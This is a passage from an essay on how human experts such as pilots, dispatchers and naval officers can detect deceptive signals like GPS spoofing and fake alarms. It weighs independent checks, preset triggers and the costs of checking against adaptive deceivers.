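In aviation, many people who might face false signals have had no preparation. Hagl and colleagues recruited air traffic controllers in Malmö, Sweden, to try a cyber-attack simulator. The controllers averaged 18 years' experience, but none had been trained on such attacks. Pilots are starting to get more help. According to NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, the FAA's updated guide to GPS interference includes suggested procedures and training recommendations. These still need testing on pilots who don't know when a false signal is coming.

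### What an independent check must do

Training can prompt an expert to look again, but the second look must use a source that the deceiver does not control. The pilots who followed a false glideslope in the simulator discovered the error from the lights beside the runway, which no radio signal could alter. Comparing two cockpit displays will not reveal a false GPS position if both take it from the same receiver. Similarly, a dispatcher who doubts a caller cannot verify the story by ringing back on a number that the caller gave her.

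The check must also fit the time available. The commander at the plastics factory had time to climb up and feel the roof. A pilot 45 seconds from landing needs something he can read at a glance, so someone has to do the slow part of the check in advance. For example, he can judge a terrain alarm much faster if he has already noted the height of the ground along his route.

Finally, the check needs a *preset trigger*, a rule for when someone must carry it out. The senior air-defence officer on the Vincennes could have checked the airliner's height himself, but he trusted his colleagues. "Check if something seems wrong" is a poor trigger because a good deception doesn't seem wrong, and the quick test in the Recognition/Metacognition model has the same weakness. Basing the trigger on the action would be safer. For example, a rule could require a crew to read an aircraft's height directly from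 the instruments before every launch, however clear the situation looks, unless the delay would endanger the ship.

### Would checks do more harm than good?

Checks can delay urgent action, which is a strong reason not to require them before every decision. But many actions can be undone, so the check can come afterwards. NFCC's *Decision-making*, the guidance from Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council, advises commanders to ask the three questions before acting where feasible, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. A dispatcher can send an engine at once, read the heat sensor while it is on its way, and call it back if it isn't needed. A pilot can climb when a terrain alarm sounds and work out his position once he is safe. When an action can't be undone, such as firing a missile, and there is no time to check first, preparation is the only protection.

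Checking can also become a way of putting off a decision. NFCC warns commanders about "decision inertia", in which they keep deliberating to no purpose because they fear the consequences of acting.

Another objection is that suspicious experts reject genuine alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service receives 1,000 alarms, of which ten are fake. Acting on a fake does 50 units of harm, and ignoring a genuine alarm does 100. A check catches eight of the ten fakes, which prevents 400 units of harm. It also delays the response to the 990 genuine alarms, which does 0.2 units of harm each, or 198 in total. The check is worthwhile if delay is the only harm it does. But if it also leads people to ignore 1% of the genuine alarms, that adds about 990 units of harm, and the service would be better off without it. If 100 of the 1,000 alarms were fake, the same check would prevent 4,000 units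 of harm and cause about 1,080.

When fakes are rare, a failed check should usually lead to a second check or a smaller response, but it should not be ignored. The example also shows why a general warning can backfire. It may make people more willing to call things fake without making them better at telling which things are, as may have happened with Tordjman's radiologists. Training people to consider other explanations seems less likely to backfire in this way. The naval officers became less likely to see an attack in the rescue scenario, and the Chicago officers became more selective about when to shoot.

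The hardest objection to answer is that attackers adapt, so training people to spot particular flaws will go out of date as fakes improve. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, note that earlier attempts to teach people to detect artificial faces had mixed results. Their own training highlighted visible errors made by image generators, which a deceiver could avoid by using a better generator or discarding flawed pictures. Aviation Week quotes a similar warning that spoofing attackers might begin using advanced equipment to lead a particular airliner off course, rather than affecting airliners by accident.

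Deceivers can also adapt to the checks. If they know that a dispatcher checks only calls from unfamiliar numbers, they can call from a familiar one. A service can make this harder by adding random checks and using evidence that is physically hard to fake, such as heat or a direct view of the ground. A deceiver might still set off checks on purpose, to slow the response to a real emergency or make people so tired of checking that they stop. The training trials described here can't show how well these defences would work, because none included an opponent who could learn what the trainees had been taught and try something else.
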